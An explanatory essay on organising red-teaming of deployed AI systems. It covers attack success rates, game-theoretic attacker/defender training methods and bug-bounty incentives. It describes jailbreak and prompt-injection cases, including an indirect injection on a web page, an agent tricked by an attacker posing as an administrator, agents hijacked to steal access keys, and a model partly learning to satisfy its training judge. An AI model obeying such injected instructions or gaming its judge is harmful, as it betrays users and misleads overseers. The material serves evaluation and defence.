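# Organising red-teaming of a deployed AI system by several independent testers

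## Who tests a deployed AI system, and what each party wants

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before hostile users exploit them. Companies that build large AI models do it before and after release, some governments run institutes for it, and outsiders do it uninvited. Employees, hired specialists, civil servants, contest entrants, academics and sometimes pseudonymous hackers may all attack the same product in the same month. They know different things about the product, see different parts of it, and most want different things from the testing. Anyone who commissions such testing or relies on its results therefore needs to ask who did the attacking and on what terms.

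### Origins

Red-teaming is much older than AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s, when its evaluators posed as attackers of classified systems. In the 1990s, organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work.

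In the best-known early case in generative AI, OpenAI began recruiting outsiders in August 2022 to attack GPT-4, which it released the following March. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies from an association of AI developers, gives their number as 41, while OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* gives it as "more than 50 experts". Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them for the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team*. The testers had each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour.

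The findings of the testers OpenAI recruited depended a good deal on their backgrounds. Andrew White, a chemical engineer, got the model to suggest a new nerve agent. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, questioned it in English and Farsi and found more invented names, numbers and events in the Farsi answers, which a team that spoke only English would have missed. OpenAI acknowledged that its recruits leaned towards people with higher education or industry experience and with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this probably influenced how they probed the model. Some of this work is now automated. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI combined internal and external jailbreak testing with automated attackers, and tested the new model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds.

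### What the testers attack

Testing a model is different from testing a system. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) define a model as the algorithm that training on data produces, and a system as one or more models joined to other components such as software, data inputs and an interface. The deployed system that people use combines the model with its filters, tools, monitoring and the developer's standing instructions.

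Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company released one underlying model as two systems that June. Claude Fable 5 went to the public behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. A tester who gets attack code out of Mythos 5 learns something about the shared model but very little about what a Fable 5 user could obtain.

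When Microsoft built its Bing chatbot on GPT-4, more than 20 of its experts first probed the raw model, and then more than 50 attacked the chatbot with its safeguards in place, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The second group started from the first group's list of risks and still found new ones. Majumdar and colleagues criticise most AI red-teaming for stopping at the model, and the Bing case supports their criticism.

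"Flaw" is the broadest word for what testers look for. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a stated or implied policy on the system's safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw need not have hurt anyone yet, whereas an incident is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation.

Jailbreaks and prompt injection are two very common kinds of attack. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses "jailbreak" to mean a prompt intended to bypass the restrictions on a model's output, for instance by asking the model to play a character who never refuses. Prompt injection adds instructions that compete with the ones the system should follow. The user may type these instructions (direct injection), or a third party may plant them in material the system will read, such as a web page or an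 email (indirect injection). The victim of indirect injection is often the user.

The web page of Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, contains a harmless indirect injection, an instruction for chatbots to include the word "cow" in their output. If someone asks a chatbot who Narayanan is, the system fetches the page and places its text in the model's input, next to the user's question. Language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so the model may treat the instruction as a command and include "cow" in its answer. An attacker could use a web page in the same way to request the user's private data.

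The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" are not used consistently. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, objects to NIST classifying jailbreaks as a type of prompt injection. The terms are easiest to distinguish if "jailbreak" refers to the aim of getting forbidden output and "injection" refers to the route an attack takes, so that a single attack can be both.

### How two testers can both be right

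Testers often summarise their results as an attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. This rate depends on the attacker's persistence as well as on the system, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show with simple arithmetic in *Comparison requires valid measurement*.

Two testers can correctly report very different success rates for the same attack on the same system if they measure different things. For example, a system whose answers vary at random might comply with a certain forbidden request one time in a hundred. The first tester measures the chance that a single attempt works and reports 1%. The second sends the request 392 times and counts the attack as a success if any attempt works. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

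The number 392 comes from a real comparison. Huang and colleagues had allowed their own jailbreaking method 392 responses per request and a rival method one, and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues also tried plain repetition on Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model from Meta. Chu and colleagues had sent 160 unaltered prompts once each and recorded 31% success. With 50 tries per prompt and a high randomness setting, Chouldechova and colleagues got 83% without any jailbreak. The two teams used different judges of success, which may account for a little of the gap. Even 83% is weak evidence of danger, because many of the prompts were innocuous; one asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

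The figure a developer should care about depends on the attacker it fears. An attacker with a script and many accounts gets hundreds of tries, but a system that bans accounts after a few suspicious requests makes those tries harder to get. Testers also have a limited number of tries, and NIST warns that evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could find. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) adds that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can never guarantee that none does.

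### The parties

The table gives the usual position of each party. Individual contracts and programmes depart from it.

| Party | What it knows | What access it has | What it gains | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | The design, the defences and past failures | Any version, with or without safeguards | Salary; a safer product for the employer | What the employer clears |
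| Contracted expert | Its own field, plus the developer's briefing | Versions the developer selects, often before release | A fee, free use of the model, reputation | What the contract allows |
| Government institute | Specialist security knowledge, plus what the developer shares | By agreement; sometimes non-public versions and details of safeguards | Evidence for policy and national security | Its findings, within the agreement |
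| Contest participant | The contest rules and public knowledge | The interface the organiser provides | Prizes, standing, enjoyment | What the contest rules allow |
| Bounty hunter | Public knowledge and experience of similar systems | Usually the public product | A payment for each valid report | Often the finding, on the programme's terms |
| Unaffiliated researcher | Public knowledge and its own earlier work | The public product, under ordinary terms of service | Publications, reputation, a safer public | Whatever it dares to; norms are unclear |
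| Hostile user | Public knowledge and tricks that circulate among attackers | The public product, and any outside material the system reads | Forbidden output, money or data | Anything; silence often pays better |

Employees usually understand the model best, but *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) points out that they may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request and that non-disclosure agreements can stop them from raising concerns in public. The essay also describes outside experts who are rewarded with clout, credits for using the model or the prospect of a job. These rewards give them a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if nobody asks them to soften a finding.

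Government institutes have more standing but still depend on the developer's consent. The UK AI Security Institute had received Anthropic's systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and data on the classifiers. Yet *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute's access matters because its testers find vulnerabilities. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes one jailbreak by the institute's experts that drew prohibited content from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied.

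Contests and bounties bring in more testers. More than 2,000 volunteers attacked large language models at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, and Anthropic takes reports of Fable 5 jailbreaks through the bounty platform HackerOne. Researchers outside such schemes are bound by the ordinary terms of service, which often forbid the requests a tester needs to make. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or appeal, and that some researchers might choose milder topics to avoid trouble. They propose a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban testers who follow stated good-faith rules. Formal reporting systems give testers only partial protection. In Longpre and colleagues' 2026 survey of 12 such systems, nine allowed public disclosure but only three let the reporter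 stay anonymous.

Within weeks of Fable 5's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" it, and posted screenshots. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's response: some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5, the rest was public information, and a true jailbreak would have to defeat the separate classifiers and give meaningful help towards serious harm. A hacker who wants credit benefits from a broad definition of "jailbreak", while a developer defending its product benefits from a narrow one. Anthropic also based part of its case on a review of its own usage data, which outsiders cannot repeat.

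Researchers at Amazon, which offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service, found a narrower bypass, a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. Anthropic then found that weaker models could reproduce the results, and trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the US government's own testers judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This is compatible with Amazon's finding, since strong safeguards can still fail in a narrow set of cases. The government had to decide how much the bypass mattered at a time when the industry had no agreed scale of severity.

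### A first game

Game theory is a compact way to describe what each party wants. In a game, each player chooses a strategy, and each combination of strategies gives every player a payoff, which is a number measuring how well that player does.

In this example, an attacker can target a developer's AI system through the chat box or through the web pages that the system reads. The developer has only enough reviewers to watch one of these routes closely on any given day. The attacker chooses a route without knowing which one the reviewers are watching. The numbers below are invented for illustration and show the attacker's successes per 100 attempts.

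| | Attacker uses the chat box | Attacker uses web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Developer watches the chat box | 10 | 50 |
| Developer watches web pages | 40 | 20 |

The number in each cell is the attacker's payoff, and the developer's payoff is the negative of that number. The two payoffs add up to zero in every cell, so this is a zero-sum game.

If the developer always has its reviewers watch the chat box, the attacker will notice, switch to web pages and succeed 50 times in 100. If the reviewers then switch to web pages, the attacker will return to the chat box and succeed 40 times in 100. Whatever the two sides choose, one of them can gain by switching. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the players here can reach one only by choosing between the chat box and web pages at random.

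If the developer watches the chat box on a random fraction *p* of days and web pages on the rest, attacks through the chat box succeed 10*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 − 30*p* times in 100, and attacks through web pages succeed 50*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 30*p* times. These rates are equal when *p* is one third, and the attacker then succeeds 30 times in 100 through either channel. If the attacker splits attempts evenly between the channels, 30 in 100 also succeed whichever channel the developer watches. Neither side can do better by changing its plan alone, so this is the equilibrium. The developer does better than by always watching the same channel, because an attacker who noticed would use the other one, and would succeed 50 times in 100 if the developer always watched the chat box or 40 if it always watched web pages.

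A bounty hunter and a developer may both gain from a successful attack, so a zero-sum model doesn't fit their relationship. The hunter earns a payment, and the developer learns of a flaw it can repair before a malicious attacker finds it.

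## Red-teaming as a zero-sum game between one attacker and one defender

A zero-sum game describes a hostile user much better than it describes a bounty hunter, because the hostile user's gain is roughly the developer's loss. Researchers who train language models to resist attacks often start from this game because it gives them a short proof that a defender at equilibrium answers safely, and a way to train automated attackers.

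### The model

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, set up the game between two language models. The attacker sends a prompt *x*, the defender gives an answer *y*, and a judge, usually a third model, gives the pair a score *r*(*x*, *y*) between −1 and 1. An unsafe answer scores −1. A bare refusal scores 0 because it is safe but unhelpful, and a safe answer can score up to 1 depending on its quality. The defender aims to raise the score and the attacker aims to lower it.

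The attacker's strategy *A* fixes how often it sends each prompt. The defender's strategy *D* fixes how often it gives each answer to each possible prompt. With E for the average over both players' random choices, the problem is:

min over *A*, max over *D*, of E[*r*(*x*, *y*)]

In the inner part of the formula, the defender picks the *D* with the highest average score for a given *A*. In the outer part, the attacker expects this and picks the *A* that makes the defender's best average score as low as possible. The game about watching the chat box or web pages had the same form, but each side had two options instead of every possible text.

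Other papers use the same structure with small changes. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), for example, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 5, and the training method converts the score into opposite rewards for the attacker and defender.

### Why an equilibrium defender is safe

Liu and colleagues prove that if the two players reach a Nash equilibrium (the kind defined earlier), the defender answers every prompt safely, even prompts the attacker never sends. Their proof is by contradiction, but the same argument can also be made directly. Let *V* be the average score at equilibrium.

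1. The defender could switch to refusing everything, which earns 0 whatever the attacker sends. At equilibrium no switch can help the defender, so *V* is at least 0.
2. Take any prompt *x*. The attacker could switch to sending *x* every time. At equilibrium no switch can help the attacker, who wants a low score, so the average score on *x* is at least *V*, and therefore at least 0.

An unsafe answer scores −1. A defender that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can therefore never give an unsafe one.

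*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result is weaker for real models, because their answers vary. Suppose a defender answers a prompt helpfully 90% of the time, scoring 0.5, and unsafely 10% of the time, scoring −1. Its average score is 0.35, which satisfies the theorem, but an attacker who sends the prompt 22 times has about a 90% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. The defender could raise its score on this prompt by never answering unsafely, but the defender gains nothing from that change if the equilibrium attacker only sends other prompts.

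The theorem also allows a useless system. If refusal is the best possible answer to even one prompt, a defender that refuses everything is in equilibrium with an attacker who sends only that prompt.

### What the proof needs

**A correct judge.** Suppose the judge gives 0.3 to working instructions for making a poison because the answer presents them as fiction. The theorem still holds for the scores, but a score above zero no longer means that the answer is safe. Training is unlikely to expose the mistake because the same judge determines the attacker's reward, so the attacker gains nothing by eliciting harmful answers that the judge scores as safe.

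The proof requires that refusal never earn less than zero. If refusing sometimes earned −0.2, step 1 would only show that *V* is at least −0.2, and a defender that otherwise refused could answer a prompt unsafely one time in five. If refusal earned more than a good answer, the defender would do best by refusing. There are good reasons to penalise refusal in a deployed system. For example, an assistant that meets a planted instruction on a web page should ignore it and finish the user's task. If it stops work instead, the attacker has still disrupted it.

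Liu and colleagues state explicitly that their theorem does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. Getting close would be nearly as good. If neither player could gain more than 0.01 by switching strategies, the same two steps would show that the score on every prompt is −0.02 or better. But it is hard to check that the attacker cannot gain more, because that is a claim about every possible prompt, and a developer can only observe that the attackers it has tried found nothing better.

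In the theorem, "every prompt" means every prompt available to the attacker in the model. Liu and colleagues' attacker sends a single text message, so the theorem does not cover long conversations, images or poisoned web pages. In a conversation, a reply that seems harmless by itself can still help the attacker on later turns. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) gives the example of a defender that redirects the conversation.

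The range of possible attacks also grows as developers extend their systems. Models that accept longer inputs, for instance, are open to many-shot jailbreaking, where the attacker fills the prompt with demonstrations of the forbidden behaviour. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) shows why this matters with a simple example. Suppose the possible attacks are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and the defence blocks the first *t* of them by round *t*. The defence eventually blocks each attack, but in every round some attack still works. A developer that will eventually fix each flaw can therefore still be running an unsafe system today.

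### Training by self-play

Liu and colleagues also turned the game into a training method called Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both roles. As the attacker, it receives a simple request and rewrites it, either to disguise a harmful request or to make a harmless one look suspicious. The model then answers the rewritten request as the defender. In each role it first reasons in text that the other role does not see. A judge model, WildGuard, labels whether the request was harmful, and whether the answer was harmful or a refusal. Reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded outputs more likely, then updates the model from both sides of the exchange.

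The harmless requests are there because a defender that met only harmful ones would learn to refuse everything. The attacker therefore also scores when it provokes the refusal of a harmless request. The defender's reward adds a term for harm to a term for refusal. Wen and colleagues use the same two terms in MAGIC, with weights of 1 and 0.5, which give the defender these rewards:

| Request | Unsafe answer | Safe answer that does not refuse | Refusal |
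|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Harmless | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The attacker receives the negative of each number. With these weights, every safe answer earns the defender more than zero and every unsafe one earns less than zero, so refusing everything still guarantees the defender at least 0.5 and the proof still holds. If the refusal term had the larger weight, refusing a harmless request would earn less than zero and step 1 would fail.

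Self-RedTeam also gives rewards for keeping to the required format and for preserving the intent of the original request, and these are not zero-sum. Liu and colleagues treat them as limits on the strategies the players may use, and argue that the theorem then applies unchanged. This argument seems to have a gap, because one of the limits is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests, but step 1 relies on the defender being free to refuse everything. The proof would need another safe strategy, such as refusing all harmful requests and no others, and telling harmful requests from harmless ones is the hard part of the problem.

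The experiments used 26,000 starting requests, half of them harmful, and five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-14B, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, fell from 74.2% to 37.2%. The model still answered 96.9% of disguised harmless requests, down from 99.2%. A comparison model trained only as a defender, against a fixed set of attacks, ended at 50.5% on the harmful requests, so an attacker that adapts seems to help here. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks shared online, the two methods performed about the same, at 10.6% and 10.4%.

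The paper's headline claim is that the attack success rate fell by up to 95%. This matches its result for a Llama model on undisguised harmful requests, where the rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

During Self-RedTeam training, the defender's rate of harmless answers against its own attacker settled near 100%, but attackers from outside the training did much better. X-Teaming, in which one model plans an attack and another carries it out over several turns of conversation, had a 76% success rate against the original Qwen2.5-14B and still had 66% after the training. The training had therefore stabilised without reaching an equilibrium that covers all attacks.

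Other teams report smaller improvements on DAN. For Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and colleagues report that attack success fell from 39.0% to 22.2%. Wen and colleagues tested the released version of the same trained model with a different judge and got 32.7% before and 32.3% after. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reproduces another team's figures, which show a fall from 39.3% to 36.6%. All three sets of figures show a large improvement on WildJailbreak, the source of Self-RedTeam's starting requests. The method probably protects against attacks that resemble its training material, but the evidence that it protects against other jailbreaks is much weaker.

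### Subgame perfection and MAGIC

The proof covers prompts the attacker never sends only because the game is zero-sum. If the defender answered one of these prompts badly, the attacker would gain by switching to it, so the players would not be in equilibrium. This reasoning can fail in a general-sum game, where the players' interests may partly align. For example, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes training an attacker and a defender whose payoffs do not sum to zero.

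Suppose an attacker profits from stolen passwords and has no interest in weapons, while the developer, as defender, would suffer from a leak of either passwords or weapon designs. The attacker sends only prompts aimed at passwords. The two could still be in Nash equilibrium even if the defender would give a weapon design to anyone who asked, because the attacker does not want the design and the defender loses nothing if nobody asks for it. A Nash equilibrium rules out a bad answer to an unused prompt only if the attacker would gain by sending that prompt.

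Wen and colleagues deal with this by treating the exchange as a sequence in which the attacker moves first and the defender responds. They require a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means the defender must give a best answer to every possible prompt. The attacker then chooses the prompts that work best against such a defender. In the example, the defender must now refuse the request for a weapon design even though the attacker never sends it.

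This requirement also ensures that every answer is safe, not just the average. For any prompt, the defender can refuse and earn at least zero, so the best possible answer also earns at least zero. A defender that sometimes gave a worse answer could raise its average by giving the best one instead. A defender that satisfies the requirement therefore gives only best answers, each of which earns at least zero.

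This argument doesn't depend on the attacker's payoffs, so it holds whatever the attacker wants. Alone, the theorem establishes only that a defender is safe if it always finds the best answer and the best answer is always safe. The difficulty lies in training such a defender. Wen and colleagues concede that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models, and their training method only approximates it.

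MAGIC uses separate models for the two roles, because Wen and colleagues expect opposite goals to pull a single shared model in conflicting directions. They first taught the attacker 20 ways of rewriting a harmful request, such as role play, appeals to authority and translation, since an ordinary model often refused to write attacks at all. Then they trained the two models in turns, freezing one while the other learned, on 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless requests. Their main experiment compared the result with Self-RedTeam. These are the figures for Qwen2.5-7B:

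| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildGuardTest (disguised harmful requests) | 36.5% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
| Attack success, DAN | 32.7% | 32.3% | 4.3% |
| Disguised harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful answered, XSTest | 94.0% | 90.4% | 94.5% |

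The improvement is large, but the judge in this table, Qwen3Guard, is also the judge that provided rewards during MAGIC's training. Wen and colleagues ran another set of tests with GPT-4o as the judge, and both sets include HarmBench, a collection of plain harmful requests. On HarmBench, the original model's attack success rate was 25.0% when judged by Qwen3Guard and 25.6% when judged by GPT-4o. The MAGIC model's rate was 1.9% with Qwen3Guard and 13.4% with GPT-4o. Other differences between the two set-ups may explain some of this gap. Still, it is what one would expect if the model had partly learned to satisfy its training judge, so anyone commissioning tests should insist on a judge that the developer did not train against.

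Wen and colleagues also trained a defender on plain harmful requests, without an attacker. Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded against this defender 12.7% of the time, compared with 19.8% for MAGIC, but it answered only 49.6% of the disguised harmless requests. In this comparison, training against an attacker that keeps changing made the defender better at telling a disguised attack from an innocent request, but did not produce the lowest attack success rate.

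### What the model offers an organiser

The game defines worst-case safety as the lowest average score the defender gets on any prompt the attacker may send. Nobody can compute this for a real system, but every tester's worst finding puts an upper limit on it. Suppose one tester tries 1,000 prompts and finds nothing, while another finds a prompt that produces an unsafe answer every time. The worst-case score is then −1, and averaging the two testers' results would hide it.

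The two measures can differ widely even within one set of tests. When Wen and colleagues ran X-Teaming against the MAGIC version of Qwen2.5-7B, 43.0% of the individual attack plans succeeded. But each harmful request came with ten plans, and for 85.4% of the requests at least one of the ten succeeded.

The game also produces a trained attacker that can test other systems. Wen and colleagues gave theirs a single attempt at each of 600 harmful requests and compared it with an untrained model in the same role. Training raised the success rate from 24.7% to 31.3% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had played no part in the training, and from 46.8% to 64.2% against Mistral-7B.

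OpenAI has done this on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker of the same name that specialises in prompt injection. It was trained against many defenders at once, with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of its main models. The attacker is rewarded when a valid attack succeeds and the defender when it finishes the user's original task, so the rewards are usually not zero-sum. GPT-Red can test attacks on the target and revise them before committing to one. On scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target, it found working attacks in far more cases than the human contestants had. It also posed as a trusted administrator to trick an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office into cutting a price to $0.50.

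OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human contestants' attacks against GPT-5.6, none of them really worked. GPT-Red, which could adapt its attacks to the new model, succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts. That is a good result, but GPT-5.6 had been trained against this same attacker. In MAGIC, the attacker that had trained with the defender succeeded 9.0% of the time, while an untrained attacker succeeded 10.5% of the time. The trained attacker should have done at least as well, so the defender had probably learned its patterns of attack. An independent test therefore needs an attacker that the developer did not train the model against.

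OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so outside organisers have to train their own attackers. They can do this without access to the system they plan to test. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker in conversations of up to five turns with GPT-4.1. It then succeeded 82% to 93% of the time against three smaller models it had not encountered in training.

Trained attackers tend to repeat themselves. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. Under self-play, where the defender also learns, no tactic exceeded 30%. Self-play does not always prevent repetition, though. Bullwinkel and colleagues used it, and their attacker still settled on a few ways of framing its requests, despite two techniques for keeping its output varied. They suspect this is why their defender remained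 weak against the DAN jailbreaks, which succeeded about a quarter of the time.

Wallace and colleagues had the same trouble in early runs with a single defender. They found that a varied group of defenders pushed the attacker to look for each one's weakness. Even so, GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, and Wallace and colleagues note that human testers may find whole classes of attack that it never tried.

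## Why testers and developers are not playing a zero-sum game

The zero-sum model has two players, but a developer who invites several testers has to consider more, and most of those testers want the developer to learn something. Even between two language models in a training run, one model's gain need not be the other's loss.

### The gibberish problem

AdvGame, the training method in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, uses separate models as attacker and defender. As in Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewrites both harmful and harmless requests. The defender should answer the harmless ones helpfully and deflect the harmful ones by offering safe information on a related topic.

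If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by confusing the defender into producing gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's job too easy. The attacker would have little reason to look for prompts that extract harmful answers, so the defender would get little practice at resisting them.

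Their solution is to give the attacker the defender's reward for the opposite kind of request:

| Request | Defender wants | Zero-sum attacker wants | AdvGame attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A good deflection | Any poor deflection, including gibberish | A helpful answer |
| Harmless | A helpful answer | Any unhelpful answer, including gibberish | A deflection |

In AdvGame, the attacker has to make a harmful request look harmless, or a harmless one look harmful. Both players get little reward for gibberish, so they share an interest in avoiding it, and the game is therefore not zero-sum.

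These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B. PAIR is an automated attack that writes readable prompts and adapts them to the target, while GCG uses access to the model's internals to search for text that breaks it.

| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench with ready-made jailbreaks | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
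| Attack success, DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% |
| Attack success, PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| Attack success, GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| Disguised harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% |

AdvGame does much better than Self-RedTeam on readable attacks and slightly worse on GCG, which it was not trained to resist. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are more mixed. DAN attacks succeeded 42.0% of the time against AdvGame and 32.3% against Self-RedTeam. The AdvGame model also answered only 69.9% of the disguised harmless requests, down from 98.8% before training.

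AdvGame changed the judge and the training algorithm as well as the rewards, so the swapped rewards may not explain all of its improvement. Its judge compares two answers and picks the better one, whereas Self-RedTeam's judge labels each answer separately. AdvGame also generates its training examples with a running average of recent versions of each model, which makes training more stable. Paulus and colleagues tested a variant that kept the separate models and swapped rewards but learned from scores, with an algorithm closer to Self-RedTeam's. Attacks against it succeeded 14.9% of the time on HarmBench and 31.7% on DAN, only a little below Self-RedTeam's rates, and 22.3% on WildJailbreak, about half of Self-RedTeam's rate. When they removed only the running average from the main version, attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 49.5%, which is worse than Self-RedTeam despite the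 swapped rewards. None of these variants changes only the rewards, so their separate contribution remains unknown.

Self-RedTeam is also less exposed to the gibberish problem than the argument implies. Its judge classifies answers by whether they are harmful and whether they are refusals, and gibberish is probably neither. On a harmless request, gibberish would be the best result for the defender and the worst for the attacker. The danger is then that the defender will produce poor answers even if the attacker doesn't try to cause them. Liu and colleagues found that training on the game's reward alone can make a model worse at ordinary conversation, so they added examples of good answers to the training. A zero-sum reward can therefore work between two models if something else maintains the quality of the answers.

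AdvGame also gives up the theorem that an equilibrium defender is always safe. Both of its models pay a penalty for moving away from their starting versions. At equilibrium, the probability that the defender gives an answer *y* is proportional to

(starting model's probability of *y*) × exp(*R*/β)

where *R* is the reward for the answer and β, the strength of the penalty, is 0.1. The attacker's prompts follow the same kind of formula. An exponential is never zero, so the attacker keeps sending every prompt its starting version could have written, if only very rarely, and the defender has a reason to answer all of them well. But the defender also keeps a tiny probability of giving every unsafe answer that its own starting version could have given.

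### What a tester and a developer both gain

A tester and a developer can both gain from a bug report. Suppose a flaw will cost the developer $200,000 if nobody reports it. A tester spends time worth $2,000 finding it, the developer spends $500 checking the report, and the bounty is *B*. Leaving aside the cost of the repair, the tester gains *B* − $2,000 and the developer gains $199,500 − *B*. Together they gain $197,500, whatever the bounty. Any bounty between $2,000 and $199,500 leaves both better off than if the tester had never looked. Within that range, their dispute over the bounty is zero-sum, since each extra dollar for the tester is a dollar less for the developer.

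The tester is in a weak position in this dispute because, by the time the two sides discuss money, the tester has already done the work and the developer has usually read the report. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes how the security researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection to hijack AI agents from all three companies and steal access keys and tokens. Anthropic paid $100 and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, paid $500. Google paid an undisclosed amount.

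Severity causes conflict because it usually determines the price, and the buyer usually decides it. In Google's bounty programmes, for example, the published table gives only the maximum reward for each kind of flaw. Google's reviewers set the final amount, with bonuses and penalties for factors such as report quality and how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025, *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*). The rules can also change after the tester has done the work. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AMD denies researcher $10,000 bug bounty reward*, reports that AMD refused to pay for a critical flaw and changed its disclosure rules retroactively.

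Testers and developers also disagree about credit and publication. A tester builds a reputation by publishing, while a developer may prefer that nobody hears about the flaw. None of the three companies in Guan's case published an advisory or entered the flaws in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so people running older versions did not know they were at risk. A model with only a tester and a developer leaves out these users, who were affected by the bargain but had no part in it.

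Testers and developers can also both lose. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, describes how Google froze its bounties for open-source software after a flood of poorly researched, AI-written reports made real vulnerabilities harder to pick out. Careful testers lose a source of income, and Google loses a source of useful reports. This could not happen in a zero-sum game, where one player's loss is the other's gain. The zero-sum model also can't explain why a company would willingly pay testers if they were its opponents. Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest bounty year, a record, according to The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties*.

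A paid tester has reasons to look for different flaws than a hostile user would. This weakens one possible argument for the zero-sum model, which is that all this bargaining happens after the attack, and that during the search the tester tries to break the system while its defences are meant to stop the tester, just as with a hostile user. That argument is reasonable if both search for the same flaws.

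### Which flaw the tester looks for

Consider a tester who has time to hunt for one of two flaws, with the same effort for each. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Chance of finding it | Bounty | Tester's expected pay | Value to developer | Developer's expected value, before paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor flaw | 0.9 | $500 | $450 | $1,000 | $900 |
| Severe flaw | 0.05 | $5,000 | $250 | $200,000 | $10,000 |

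The tester looks for the minor flaw, although searching for the severe one is worth eleven times as much to the developer. A hostile user whose gain equalled the developer's loss would look for the severe flaw. The developer could therefore keep receiving valid reports about minor flaws while learning almost nothing about the severe one.

To change the tester's choice, the developer has to offer a bounty *B* for a severe flaw such that 0.05*B* is more than $450, so *B* must exceed $9,000. The developer would pay this bounty only one time in twenty, so at $9,000 the expected payment is $450, the same as it already expects to pay for the minor flaw. For practically the same money, it would get a search worth $10,000 instead of $900.

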